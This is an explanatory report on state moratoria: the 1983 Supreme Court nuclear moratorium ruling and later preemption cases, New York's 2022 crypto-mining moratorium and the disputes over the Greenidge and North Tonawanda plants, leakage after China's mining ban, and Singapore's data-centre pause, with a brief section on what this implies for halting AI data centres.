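The utilities' main argument was that Congress had made the federal government the sole regulator of everything nuclear. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, answered by tracing the history of federal regulation. Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. When Congress let private companies build reactors, it gave a federal commission control over nuclear materials and radiation hazards. It did not give the commission the job of deciding whether a region needed another power plant or could afford one. The NRC did not claim that job either, and in 1982 it repealed its rules on whether a utility had the money to build a reactor. White thought it almost inconceivable that Congress wanted no one to make these decisions, so he concluded that they remained with the states.

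The Court still had to decide which side of the line the moratorium fell on. California's lawyers, led by Laurence Tribe, had argued that a state may refuse new reactors, even on safety grounds, until the federal government satisfies its concerns. White rejected this, writing that a moratorium grounded in safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field", so the law needed another rationale.

Justice White found a non-safety reason for the law in a 1976 report by the Assembly committee that had proposed the bills. The report described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The committee reasoned that without a place to send spent fuel, storage pools would fill up, and utilities would face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down.

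The utilities gave several reasons to doubt that the law's purpose was economic. They argued that a federally approved disposal method would lift the moratorium however expensive it was. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. They also argued that the state's Public Utilities Commission could already reject uneconomic plants one at a time. White answered that the waste problem was the same for every plant and the legislature could settle it once. Proposition 15 and the companion section on underground reactors mentioned public health and safety, but neither was before the Court, and the voters had rejected the proposition.

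White was least convincing on plants outside the state. The utilities asked why California, if it was worried about cost, had not stopped them from building reactors elsewhere. White called the problem hypothetical and saw no indication that California utilities were considering building any. But Edison, one of the two companies before him, already owned a share of Palo Verde, then under construction in Arizona. The plant exposed Edison's customers to much the same waste costs, and the 1976 law did nothing about them. This does not prove that the legislature's real concern was safety, since a state may deal with only part of a problem.

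White declined to look further into the legislature's motive because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, which makes such a search unreliable. The search would also achieve little, because a state determined to stop reactors could have its utility regulators reject each one on economic grounds. If states abused that authority, Congress could take it away. The Court therefore accepted California's "avowed economic purpose". On this reasoning, a state may halt new reactors if it can point to a believable reason other than radiation, even if that reason did not motivate every legislator who voted for the halt.

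### Did it conflict with federal waste policy or the promotion of nuclear power?

Second, the utilities argued that California had contradicted a federal decision. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council had asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it knew that permanent disposal was possible, and the NRC had refused. The Supreme Court answered that the NRC had judged only that it was safe to go ahead, not whether it was wise to invest. An NRC license permits a utility to build a reactor but does not require it to, so a utility could comply with both governments by not building one.

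In April 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment by Senator James McClure to the bill that became the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The amendment declared that the new program satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. It was aimed at laws like California's and might have ended the moratorium before a repository existed. The House removed it, and Representative Richard Ottinger, who managed the bill there, said the purpose of removing it was to ensure "that there be no preemption". White did not think the Court should read into the Act a rule that Congress had considered and dropped.

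The utilities' remaining argument, which had persuaded Enright, was that the moratorium frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White said this argument had "considerable force". He rejected the Ninth Circuit's suggestion that Congress had become less enthusiastic about nuclear power since 1974, and said promoting it remained a primary purpose of the Act. But Congress had not put that purpose above everything else. It had left states enough authority over electricity for nuclear development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons", and if the result undercut federal policy, only Congress could change the division of power.

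In July 1983, the law professor Dan Tarlock wrote in the Environmental Law Reporter that the decision had surprised many observers, and he called it a milestone for federalism. About thirty states had supported California in briefs, including Illinois and South Carolina, which relied heavily on nuclear power. They did not oppose reactors but wanted to keep control over which power plants were built.

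### What the concurrence would have allowed

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but rejected the majority's statement about safety. He argued that Congress had given the federal government control over how companies build and operate reactors, but had left states to decide whether to have them at all. In his view, a state ban would be valid even if legislators passed it because they feared a core meltdown.

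Blackmun's best argument was that if states may not weigh the special risks of nuclear power, only the utility that wants to build the plant will. The NRC asks whether a proposed reactor meets its standards, and does not compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of coal or any other source a state might choose. Blackmun also observed that a moratorium holds back nuclear power by the same amount whatever the legislators' motives, so it is odd for its validity to depend on them.

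He also pointed out that the majority did not need its statement about safety, because it had already found California's purpose to be economic. Such a remark, called dictum, does not strictly bind later courts, but lower courts have followed it.

### How later courts treated motive

The Supreme Court soon made clear that federal control over radiation safety did not override every state law that touched on it. The journal article *State regulation of nuclear power and national energy policy* identifies the 1983 decision and *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, decided the following January, as the two cases that redefined the boundary between state and federal power. In *Silkwood* the Court let a jury award punitive damages under Oklahoma law against a company whose plant had exposed a worker to plutonium. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it said that a state law's purpose is not the only test.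 Federal law also overrides a state law that directly and substantially affects the safety decisions of people who build or run nuclear facilities.

Vermont deliberately tested the rule with its only reactor, Vermont Yankee, whose federal license was due to expire in March 2012. Act 160, a 2006 law, barred the plant from running past that date without the legislature's approval, and an earlier law, Act 74, put a similar condition on storing the spent fuel it would produce. The state Senate voted against an extension in 2010. The NRC renewed the license in 2011, and the plant's owner, Entergy, sued.

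After closely reviewing the legislative record, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013) that the Atomic Energy Act displaced both laws. The chair of a state Senate committee had replied, "OK, let's find another word for safety", when told that the state could not regulate for safety, according to *Federal appeals court: State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee* in The Commons, a local newspaper. Judge Christopher Droney wrote that this was part of a consistent effort by the law's drafters to hide their purpose behind statements they thought the 1983 decision would permit.

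Vermont had objected in its reply brief that the 1983 decision barred judges from inferring a legislature's "true motive" from individual members' remarks. White's opinion supports both sides. He wrote that the Court had to determine whether the California law had a nonsafety rationale, and three pages later that it should not get drawn into searching for the state's true motive. California had a committee report that explained the financial problem, and a condition in its law left the safety judgment to the federal government. Vermont had given its legislators an open-ended veto over a single working reactor, and its record contained remarks like the committee chair's. Two weeks after winning, Entergy announced that it would close the plant because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable, and the plant shut down at the end of 2014.

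Six years later, in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a state moratorium on uranium mining. Since the early 1980s, Virginia had refused to accept applications to mine uranium until its legislature set up a permit program, which it never did. A company that wanted to mine the Coles Hill deposit, the largest known in the country, argued that the state was really worried about radiation from two later steps, processing the ore and storing the leftover rock (called tailings), both of which the NRC regulates.

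Virginia won six to three, but no majority agreed on how to treat the state's motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a lead opinion joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that the NRC's authority over uranium begins only after it is mined. Mining on private land was for the state to regulate, so Virginia's reasons for the ban did not matter. He warned that searching for hidden motives would lead lawyers to question legislators about their private thoughts, and could lead courts to uphold one state's law while striking down an identical law in a neighboring state. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that mining fell outside the area reserved for federal regulation but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive unnecessary. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues dissented, arguing that a state could not use its power over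 mining to regulate the safety of processing.

Gorsuch left the 1983 decision in place. He read it as allowing courts to examine the state's purpose because California had regulated the building of nuclear plants, which comes close to the core of the NRC's authority. A state that halts reactors today should therefore expect judges to examine its reasons.

### What this means for drafting a nuclear moratorium

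A state that wants to stop reactors is safest if it decides only whether companies may build them. White warned that a state rule on how a company builds or operates a reactor would conflict with the NRC's authority even if the legislature's reasons were economic. The state is also safer if it ties the halt to an economic problem and leaves any question about radiation to a federal agency. California's waste condition does all of this. Its drafters commissioned a policy analysis that discussed cost at length, and seven years later that analysis became the state's best evidence.

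Worries about cost and worries about safety often lead to the same statute, so a legislature can usually get the halt it wants by citing cost, but may lose it by admitting that safety was a motive. Enright foresaw this in 1979. The majority answered that Congress could step in, which it has not done. Today's defenders of the California law are less careful to avoid safety arguments. Christie's case for it in the Sierra Club article, for instance, rests partly on reactor safety. Such remarks cannot change what the legislature recorded in 1976. But if legislators rewrite the waste section after the Energy Commission's 2028 assessment, they will create a new record, and a company that wants to build could search it for safety motives, as Entergy did in Vermont.

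### Is there a similar trap for AI?

States could not halt nuclear plants over radiation safety because a federal statute reserved that subject to a federal agency. As of early December 2026, no federal statute gives any agency similar exclusive authority over AI safety. A legislature could therefore openly say that it was halting data centers because it feared the AI they would run, and the 1983 decision would not count against it. The state might still face other constitutional objections, such as a claim that it was burdening interstate commerce, and federal officials are trying to displace state AI laws by other means.

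Congress could still create the trap later, because a federal statute can displace state laws already on the books, as the McClure amendment nearly did. If Congress set up a federal licensing system for advanced AI and, as in 1954, left electricity and land use to the states, a moratorium adopted to protect ratepayers would have roughly the defense that California had, while one adopted to prevent an AI catastrophe would look more like Vermont's. Legislators who expect such a statute have a reason to keep the legislative record focused on power bills and water, even if they are worried about AI itself.

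That caution could work against someone whose real aim is to slow AI, because a halt justified by cost naturally ends when the cost problem is solved. California avoided this difficulty because the lack of a waste repository was both a financial risk and a safety concern, so one condition covered both. With data centers, the cost and safety concerns are separate. A developer that pays for its own grid upgrades or provides its own power plant has resolved the complaint behind New York's 2026 order, regardless of what it plans to train there.

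## What did New York's 2022 crypto mining moratorium do before it lapsed?

New York's legislators could openly say that they were worried about climate change because no federal agency licenses cryptocurrency mining, whereas California had to show that its nuclear law was about money. New York's mining moratorium, Chapter 628 of the Laws of 2022, opens with findings that climate change threatens the state and that more proof-of-work mining would make its climate targets harder to meet. The moratorium lapsed on November 22, 2024, before the state had published even a draft of the study the law required. Only two plants of the kind it targeted are known to have powered miners in New York, and both kept running.

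### Old power plants with a new customer

Greenidge Generation owns a former coal plant at Dresden, on the western shore of Seneca Lake. Atlas Holdings, a private equity firm, bought the plant in 2014 and began mining Bitcoin there in 2019, according to *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026). By then the plant burned natural gas and could produce about 107 MW. In the Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle*, Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian, a local group that opposes the plant, says its owners first presented it as a "peaker", a plant that runs only when demand is high, and expected to run it about 6% of the year.

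A peaker earns money in the few hours when electricity is expensive, but mining machines can use power at any hour. According to Greenidge's own figures, reported in Inside Climate News' *New York Bitcoin Miners Are Buying Up Power Plants*, its plant sent 203,918 megawatt-hours to the grid in 2018 (a megawatt-hour is one megawatt sustained for an hour). In 2020 it sent slightly more, 215,588, and generated another 132,215 for mining, or 38% of its output.

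Greenidge's greenhouse gas emissions over the preceding twelve months rose from 28,000 tons in January 2020 to 243,000 tons that December, according to New York Focus' *A New Threat to New York's Clean Energy Goals* (2021). That rise overstates the effect of mining, because the plant barely ran in 2019 and must have emitted far more than 28,000 tons to generate the power it sold in 2018. But the report still gave legislators good reason to worry. The mining machines were drawing only 19 MW in March 2021, less than a fifth of the plant's capacity, and its 2020 emissions were well below its annual allowance of 641,000 tons. Greenidge could mine several times as much without asking the state for a larger allowance.

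A second plant was about to follow. Digihost, a mining company now called Digi Power X, agreed in 2021 to buy a 55 MW gas plant in North Tonawanda, near Buffalo. Until then, the plant had produced 0.9% to 4% of what it could generate in a year, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the plant's opponents in court.

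New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019, usually called the Climate Act, requires the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. If miners kept buying little-used gas plants and running them around the clock, the state would miss those targets by a wider margin.

### What Chapter 628 froze

Assemblywoman Anna Kelles, a Democrat from the Finger Lakes, introduced the bill in May 2021. The legislature passed it in June 2022. Governor Hochul signed it on November 22, and it took effect the same day.

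The freeze takes up two paragraphs of the law's text, as published by the New York State Senate. The first barred the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing new air permits to carbon-fueled plants that supplied miners behind the meter. It covered plants that did so "in whole or in part", so an owner could not avoid the ban by selling most of the electricity to the grid.

The second paragraph blocked permit renewals only if they sought or would allow an increase in the electricity that miners used, so a plant that was already mining could renew its permit and continue at the same level.

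The law's last clause applied both paragraphs only to applications filed after the law took effect. Greenidge's permit had expired in 2021 and the company had already applied to renew it, so the freeze did not apply to the plant that had prompted the law.

Both paragraphs applied only when an owner needed something from DEC. An owner with a valid permit and plenty of unused allowance needed nothing until the permit came up for renewal, which for plants like Greenidge happens every five years. Greenidge was already operating as an ordinary power plant with a permit when it added mining machines in 2019. If another company had done the same in 2023, the text of Chapter 628 would probably not have stopped it until its next renewal.

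### What stayed legal

The law's biggest omission was that it placed no limit on how much grid electricity miners could buy, even though New York's grid relies heavily on gas and more demand means that power plants somewhere burn more of it. Miners could also run on their own hydroelectric, wind, solar or nuclear power. The law did not restrict cryptocurrencies that do not use proof-of-work. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had abandoned proof-of-work in September 2022, so the law mainly concerned Bitcoin by the time Hochul signed it.

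Internet and Technology Law's *New York Legislature Passes Moratorium on Crypto Mining Operations* (2022) pointed out, before Hochul signed, that existing miners would not have to stop either. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which lobbies for Bitcoin, used this as an argument against the bill: it would leave existing emissions alone while pushing new mining, and its emissions, to other places. The first half of that objection is correct. (The second depends on where miners go.)

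The legislature may have had a good reason to leave out mines that run on grid power. DEC already issued air permits to power plants, while a warehouse of computers that buys its electricity from a utility has no smokestack and needs no such permit. But leaving them out meant the law missed most of the industry, as a state study later showed.

### The study and its deadline

Chapter 628 also ordered DEC to prepare a generic environmental impact statement on all proof-of-work mining in New York, including mining on grid power. It had to cover the number and location of mining operations, the amount and source of electricity each one used, and their emissions, water use, public health effects, and economic costs and benefits. DEC had to take comments on a draft for 120 days, hold a hearing in each of eight regions, and publish the final version within one year of the law taking effect.

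That gave the state the first year to study mining and the second to act on the findings while the freeze still held. DEC needed to publish a draft by late July 2023 to finish by November 22, 2023. It was just starting work in late November 2022 (DeWitt, 2022). It did not issue a draft scope, which lists the questions a study will cover, until January 2024, two months after the whole study was due. It issued the final scope on April 10, 2024 (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation, 2024).

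In the autumn of 2024, a month before the moratorium ended, DEC declined to tell Axios how the study was going. Kyle Schneps of Foundry Digital, a New York mining company, expected the state to use the study to make the moratorium more permanent. Earthjustice wanted much the same outcome and urged Hochul to give DEC the resources to finish the study. The moratorium lapsed on schedule because its end date did not depend on the study. DEC published the draft six months later, in May 2025, and took comments until September 25.

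The day after comments closed, Earthjustice announced that it and 27 other organizations had urged DEC to finalize the study as soon as possible. Reinvent Albany (2025), a government watchdog group, republished the statement. As of early December 2026, DEC does not appear to have finalized the study, which is three years overdue. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

### What the draft found

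The draft identified 11 mining operations in New York and estimated that together they emitted three million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), a law firm's summary. DEC had little data for this estimate because mining companies do not have to report their electricity use, and Chapter 628 ordered DEC to find out how much they use without giving it the power to make them answer. DEC therefore assumed that all 11 operations used proof-of-work and ran constantly at full capacity, so three million tons is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

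Even as an upper limit, the figure shows that the moratorium covered little of the industry. Greenidge's permit allowed it to emit 641,000 tons a year, and Digihost told DEC that it planned to emit 312,000 tons a year at North Tonawanda. Together, these amounts are less than a third of the total. Most of the rest presumably comes from miners that use grid power, and the moratorium did not apply to them.

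DEC expected emissions from miners using grid power to fall, because it assumed that renewable sources would supply 70% of the grid's power by 2030, as the Climate Act requires. It acknowledged that the state might miss that target and that more mining would make it harder to meet. The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, had already reported in the summer of 2024 that New York was unlikely to reach 70% by then, partly because of large new users of electricity.

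The draft estimated that emissions from existing operations would cause roughly $10.6 billion in damage between 2024 and 2050, according to the New York State Assembly's *Krueger, Kelles Introduce Legislation to Establish Cryptocurrency Mining Excise Tax*. It did not recommend any one policy. According to Arnold & Porter, its options ranged from requiring miners to disclose their energy sources, or to use less power when the grid is short, to banning proof-of-work mining outright.

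Earthjustice and its allies complained that the draft overlooked mining's effect on other customers' bills. Research that Kelles cites put the added cost at $79 million a year for individuals and $165 million for small businesses. In 2025 she and state senator Liz Krueger proposed a tax on the electricity that miners use, rising to five cents a kilowatt-hour for consumption above 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, about what a 2.3 MW operation uses running around the clock. By the sponsors' figures, large miners pay as little as two to five cents a kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the top rate would at least double the cost of the power it applied to. The tax would cover miners on the grid and exempt only small operations and those that run entirely on their own renewable power. It would reach many more miners than the 2022 freeze, but it would not bar any of them from operating.

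### A bill to make the freeze wait for the study

In February 2025, three months after the moratorium lapsed, Kelles introduced a bill, A5353, to bring it back. The bill would have replaced the two-year limit with an end date one year after DEC completed the study. It would also have barred any proof-of-work miner from connecting to the grid if the Public Service Commission or the state's grid operator found that the connection threatened reliability or affordable rates.

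The Business Council of New York State's *A.5353 (Kelles)* opposed the bill, arguing that it would hurt businesses, workers and economic development. Kelles was the bill's only sponsor, and it never left the Assembly's environmental committee. According to BillTrack50's *NY A05353*, the Assembly killed it on July 16, 2025, by striking out its enacting clause.

If A5353 had passed, the freeze would still be in force in December 2026 because the study is unfinished, and it would last for at least another year after DEC finished. Under the 2022 law, delay hurt the moratorium's supporters because the freeze ended before the study was done, whereas A5353 would have shifted that burden to miners. Under either version, DEC would have controlled the timetable and could simply have missed any deadline it faced.

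### Greenidge and the Climate Act

The state did try to shut Greenidge down, but it used the Climate Act. DEC refused to renew the plant's air permit in June 2022, almost five months before Hochul signed the moratorium. Columbia Law School quotes DEC's reasoning that emissions had risen dramatically since 2019 because the plant now mainly generated power for mining instead of for the grid.

The dispute was over section 7(2) of the Climate Act. Under that section, a state agency issuing a permit must consider whether its decision is inconsistent with the state's emission limits or would interfere with meeting them. If so, the agency must explain in detail why the decision is justified anyway, and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the emissions. Greenidge argued that the section gave DEC no authority to refuse a permit.

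An administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the department, ruled against Greenidge on that point in September 2023, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*. The judge also held that the purpose of the electricity was irrelevant to the first step, so a ton of carbon dioxide from mining counts the same against the emission limits as a ton from heating homes. The purpose could count in the second step, where emissions from mining may be harder to justify.

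DEC later made its refusal final, and Greenidge sued in August 2024. In its complaint, Greenidge accused DEC of acting as a "de facto climate czar" and of refusing the permit because the agency disapproved of mining. The company also said it had already cut the plant's emissions by 70% from 1990 levels and had offered further cuts.

On November 14, 2024, eight days before the moratorium lapsed, a state trial court annulled DEC's refusal to give Greenidge a permit. The court agreed that DEC could deny a permit under the Climate Act and that this permit was inconsistent with the emission limits, and it rejected the claim that DEC had secretly made a policy against mining. But DEC had never taken the next step of assessing whether the plant was justified, so it had to reconsider. Greenidge appealed the ruling on DEC's authority, and its plant kept running throughout.

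The two sides settled on November 7, 2025, the week before a scheduled hearing on the permit. By 2030, Greenidge must cut its permitted emissions by 44% and its actual emissions by 25%, according to its announcement on Business Wire. In return, DEC agreed that the plant would comply with the Climate Act and agreed to issue the permit after public comment. Greenidge withdrew its appeal in December, and the appeals court dismissed it on February 11, 2026.

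The 44% cut in allowed emissions may demand less than the 25% cut in actual emissions, depending on the year the 25% cut starts from. If the 44% cut starts from the allowance of 641,000 tons that New York Focus reported in 2021, the new ceiling is about 359,000 tons, well above the 243,000 tons that the plant emitted in 2020. Taylor accused Hochul of "capitulating to Greenidge". Dale Irwin, the company's president, called the permit "tough" but "fair" and said the cuts went far beyond what the Climate Act required. The permit sets the only binding limit on mining emissions that New York has obtained from either plant, and that limit came from a lawsuit over this one permit.

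### Mining begins in North Tonawanda during the freeze

The Public Service Commission let Digihost's purchase of the North Tonawanda plant go ahead in 2022, and Digihost began mining there in early 2023, a few months into the moratorium. It could start without a new air permit because the plant already had one. Digihost planned to emit 312,000 tons a year, which according to Earthjustice is more than double what the plant had emitted in the previous seven years combined.

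Residents complained of constant noise, and in July 2024 the city council adopted its own two-year moratorium on crypto mining. The plant was still mining in October 2025, when *NY lawmakers launch effort to clamp down on crypto mining* (Zhang, 2025) named it alongside Greenidge. One of the bills described in that article would have barred companies from operating on expired air permits, as Greenidge had done since 2021.

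Here too, opponents made more progress with the Climate Act. The Clean Air Coalition of Western New York and the Sierra Club sued the Public Service Commission for allowing the sale without considering its effect on emissions. The Commission said it had not approved the sale, only ruled that it needed no further review. A trial judge disagreed on November 14, 2024, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on May 28, 2026. Justice Powers (2026), in *Matter of Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, Inc*, wrote that state law requires the Commission's consent to such a sale, so a ruling that let it proceed was an approval and the Climate Act applied.

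The decision does not close the plant. More than three years after mining started, the Commission must do the analysis it skipped. Earthjustice's *Appeals Court Delivers Blow to North Tonawanda Crypto Operation* noted that the state had by then weakened parts of the Climate Act, so opponents of future plants may have less legal basis for a challenge.

### Did the moratorium change anything?

The best case for the moratorium is that it deterred companies from proposing more plants like these. This could have happened even though there appears to be no public record of DEC turning away an application because of the freeze, since a company that knew about the freeze would not have spent money applying. A closed plant without a valid permit could not have reopened to power miners while the law was in force, which may have put off some buyers.

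Mining had become much less profitable by the time the law took effect, however, and few companies would have wanted such a plant anyway. Bitcoin peaked at nearly $69,000 in November 2021 and was worth about $16,000 in the week Hochul signed. The total hash rate rose by more than half over the same year, so each machine won a smaller share of the coins. A machine that earned a dollar a day in November 2021 earned less than 20 cents a day a year later. Natural gas was also unusually expensive in 2022. The drop in miners' demand for power plants between 2021 and 2023 was therefore mostly due to the crash.

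The end of the moratorium is not a much better test of its effect. Bitcoin was close to $100,000 by then, about six times its price at the start, but a given machine earned about as much as it had in November 2022 because the reward for each block had halved in April 2024 and the total hash rate had nearly tripled. Almost a year after the lapse, Greenidge and Digi Power X were still the two gas-plant miners that lawmakers were trying to restrain. That could be because the moratorium had been holding back very little, or because it had persuaded companies to look elsewhere.

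Greenidge is now giving up mining for financial reasons. In the first half of 2026 it spent 171.5% of a Bitcoin's value to mine one, compared with 71.4% a year earlier, according to Mantius. In July it renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and announced plans for AI data centers. It has permission to draw 60 MW from the grid at Dresden and has asked for 200 MW more, so a plant that used to sell power to the grid may become a large buyer.

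DEC would not say whether the state's July 2026 data center order covers the project, and said it had received no application for the change of use, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The 2022 moratorium would not apply to AI computing even if it were still in force.

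## Where do miners and data centers go when one place stops them?

The Bitcoin Policy Institute objected that New York's law would push mining and its emissions elsewhere. That objection matters for any moratorium meant to have effects beyond its borders. A state that halts mining to limit climate change, or halts data centers to slow AI, achieves little if the same machines run somewhere else. But a town still protects its wells by halting a data center, even if the developer builds in the next county.

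### Measuring leakage

Economists express leakage as a fraction:

**leakage = increase elsewhere ÷ cut at home**

Both numbers should include only what the restriction caused. The top number should exclude growth in Texas mining that would have happened anyway, and the bottom one should exclude projects that would have failed anyway, as Sundesert probably would have. At 0%, the whole cut is a real reduction, and at 100%, the restriction has only moved the activity elsewhere.

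The leakage fraction doesn't account for delays. If a hypothetical state blocked 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of data centers, developers might respond by building 0.7 GW in other states, opening a year later than the blocked projects would have. Leakage would be 70%, but the world would still lose 0.3 GW permanently and 0.7 GW for one year.

The total loss is the sum of those losses, each multiplied by how long it lasts. Over the first two years, the blocked projects would have supplied 2 GW-years of capacity and the replacements supply only 0.7, so the world loses 65%. Over ten years it loses 3.7 GW-years out of 10, or 37%, and the loss approaches 30% over longer periods. A moratorium with high leakage can therefore still hold an industry back for a while, which may be enough for someone who only wants time to write rules.

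### China's 2021 mining ban

For years China hosted more than half of all Bitcoin mining, and four provinces had almost 90% of China's share. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia offered cheap coal power, while Sichuan and Yunnan offered cheap hydropower. On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, the country's highest administrative body, promised a crackdown. By June 18 all four provinces had ordered miners to stop.

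The global network's hash rate fell immediately, reaching 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, a billion billion guesses a second) on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it was back up to 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. Analysts infer these figures from how quickly new blocks appear, so the number for any single day is rough, but the recovery clearly took about six months.

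Bitcoin's design encouraged the recovery. Its mining puzzle gets easier when machines drop out, so China's ban increased the earnings of miners in other countries, and many of them expanded.

The Cambridge researchers estimate each country's share from the internet addresses of miners who connect to several large mining pools, groups that combine their machines and split the rewards. The figures marked "about" in this table follow from the shares they published.

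| Country | August 2021, EH/s (share) | January 2022, EH/s (share) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 (35.4%) | 71.0 (37.8%) |
| China | 0 | about 39.6 (21.1%) |
| Kazakhstan | about 21.8 (18.1%) | 24.8 (13.2%) |
| Canada | 11.5 (9.6%) | 12.2 (6.5%) |
| Russia | 13.6 (11.2%) | 8.7 (4.7%) |

The United States gained the most, but the ban doesn't explain all of its growth. Its share of the hash rate had already doubled between January and June 2021, from 10.6% to 21.8%. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share was falling sharply even before the June crackdown. A destination can also run out of capacity, as Kazakhstan did. Its hash rate peaked in October 2021, and then power outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue those who were unregistered.

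China's reported hash rate was zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped and spent the summer disguising their location through foreign servers. If so, the early figures exaggerated both China's fall and other countries' gains. The drop in the worldwide total is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on miners' reported locations.

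China's mining ban is still in force, but miners continue to evade it. In late October 2025 China had about 14% of the world's hash rate, or 145 EH/s, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. The entire world had roughly that much in January 2021, although newer machines use much less electricity for each guess.

### What the move did to electricity use and emissions

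Electricity records give a better measure of leakage than hash rates because miners can't disguise them as easily. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after May 2021 and found that the ban cut electricity use in the four by about 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, equal to some 6,400 MW of constant demand. Of the four, only Sichuan showed no fall, perhaps because miners there could use small dams that regulators didn't monitor.

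Customs records show that miners moved to the United States after the ban, when U.S. imports of mining machines grew 58% more than imports of similar electronics. The economists then compared five U.S. mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California) with the other states. Electricity use in the five rose by about 2,078 gigawatt-hours a month. Businesses accounted for the increase, and household use did not rise.

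George and colleagues analyzed both countries together and estimated an average monthly fall of 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of the four provinces and an average monthly rise of 419 in each of the five states. Leakage was therefore (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692), or 31%. For electricity from fossil fuels, it was 37%.

These figures are approximate. Dividing the separate estimates for each country, 2,078 by 4,679, gives leakage of 44%. The calculation also leaves out Kazakhstan and every other destination, although the economists found no significant rise in national electricity use in the other main mining countries. A reasonable estimate of leakage is between a third and a half.

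The hash rate could recover completely even if less than half of the electricity use moved, partly because the network was already growing. Without the ban, it would presumably have been larger still by the end of 2021. Miners also replaced old machines with newer ones that do more work per watt. The recovery in the total hash rate is therefore weak evidence that leakage was complete.

Researchers disagree about whether China's ban helped the climate. Alex de Vries and three colleagues estimated in the journal Joule that Bitcoin mining emitted 558 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in August 2021, 17% more than in 2020 (Fortune, 2022). Miners had lost China's hydropower. Coal's share of their electricity fell from 39% to 30%, but more of it came from Kazakhstan, whose old coal plants emit about 50% more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than China's.

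That estimate concerns emissions per unit of electricity, whereas George and colleagues measured total fossil generation over about two years and found a net fall of 3,554 gigawatt-hours a month across China and the United States. The Joule study also assigned each miner the average power mix of its region, so a miner in Yunnan counted as mostly clean, while the economists looked at which power plants changed their output. Fossil generation fell even in Yunnan, where more than 80% of electricity is renewable, which suggests that the miners had been using hydropower and leaving other customers to rely on coal.

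Yunnan is an uncertain example, because two huge dams opened there and in Sichuan within weeks of the ban and could have displaced coal by themselves. But fossil generation also fell clearly in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where little new hydropower opened. The ban probably reduced global emissions, though by less than it reduced China's. Some of the difference came from old coal plants in American crypto-mining states, which ran 1.8 hours a day longer after the ban while similar plants elsewhere in the country were cutting back.

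### Which US states gained, and did New York lose?

Miners who came to the United States mostly went where others were already mining. Imports of mining machines grew 89% more in the five mining states than in other states, again relative to similar products. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap power, available hosting space and favorable new laws as possible reasons.

Two counts from late 2021 put New York among the leading mining states but differ on its share of the hash rate. In October the mining pool Foundry placed it first with 19.9%, ahead of Kentucky (18.7%), Georgia (17.3%) and Texas (14%), according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining In The U.S*. The Cambridge count for December placed Georgia first with 30.8%, followed by Texas (11.2%), Kentucky (10.9%) and New York (9.8%). The counts differ because Foundry included only its own members while Cambridge combined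 data from more than one pool, not because New York lost half its miners in two months.

Both counts predate New York's moratorium by about a year, so neither can show its effect. No public series of state hash rates seems to run through November 2022, when the law took effect. George and colleagues, writing almost four years later, still had only the December 2021 snapshot. They found that electricity use rose in all five mining states, including New York, in data that run to July 2023, eight months into the moratorium. But they were measuring the effect of China's ban, not of New York's law.

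No study appears to have isolated the effect of New York's November 2022 crypto mining moratorium. A researcher would need monthly mining figures from before and after the law for both New York and a similar state without a moratorium, and would have to separate the law's effect from that of the crash in mining profits. Even then, the effect might be too small to detect because the law covered so little of the industry.

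### Singapore's pause

Singapore stopped new data centers in 2019 without passing a law. The government stopped approving them and did not publicly acknowledge the pause until late 2020, according to a trade magazine feature republished as BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025). Companies discovered the pause when they could no longer get permits, though the government says it informed the industry in 2019.

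*Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry to a member of parliament, describes a pause on new data centers. The government would release no more State land for them and would allow none to be developed on State land already in use. It owns most of the land in Singapore, so this stopped nearly all new data centers. The pause had no size threshold or set end date and would last until officials finished reviewing how the industry could grow sustainably.

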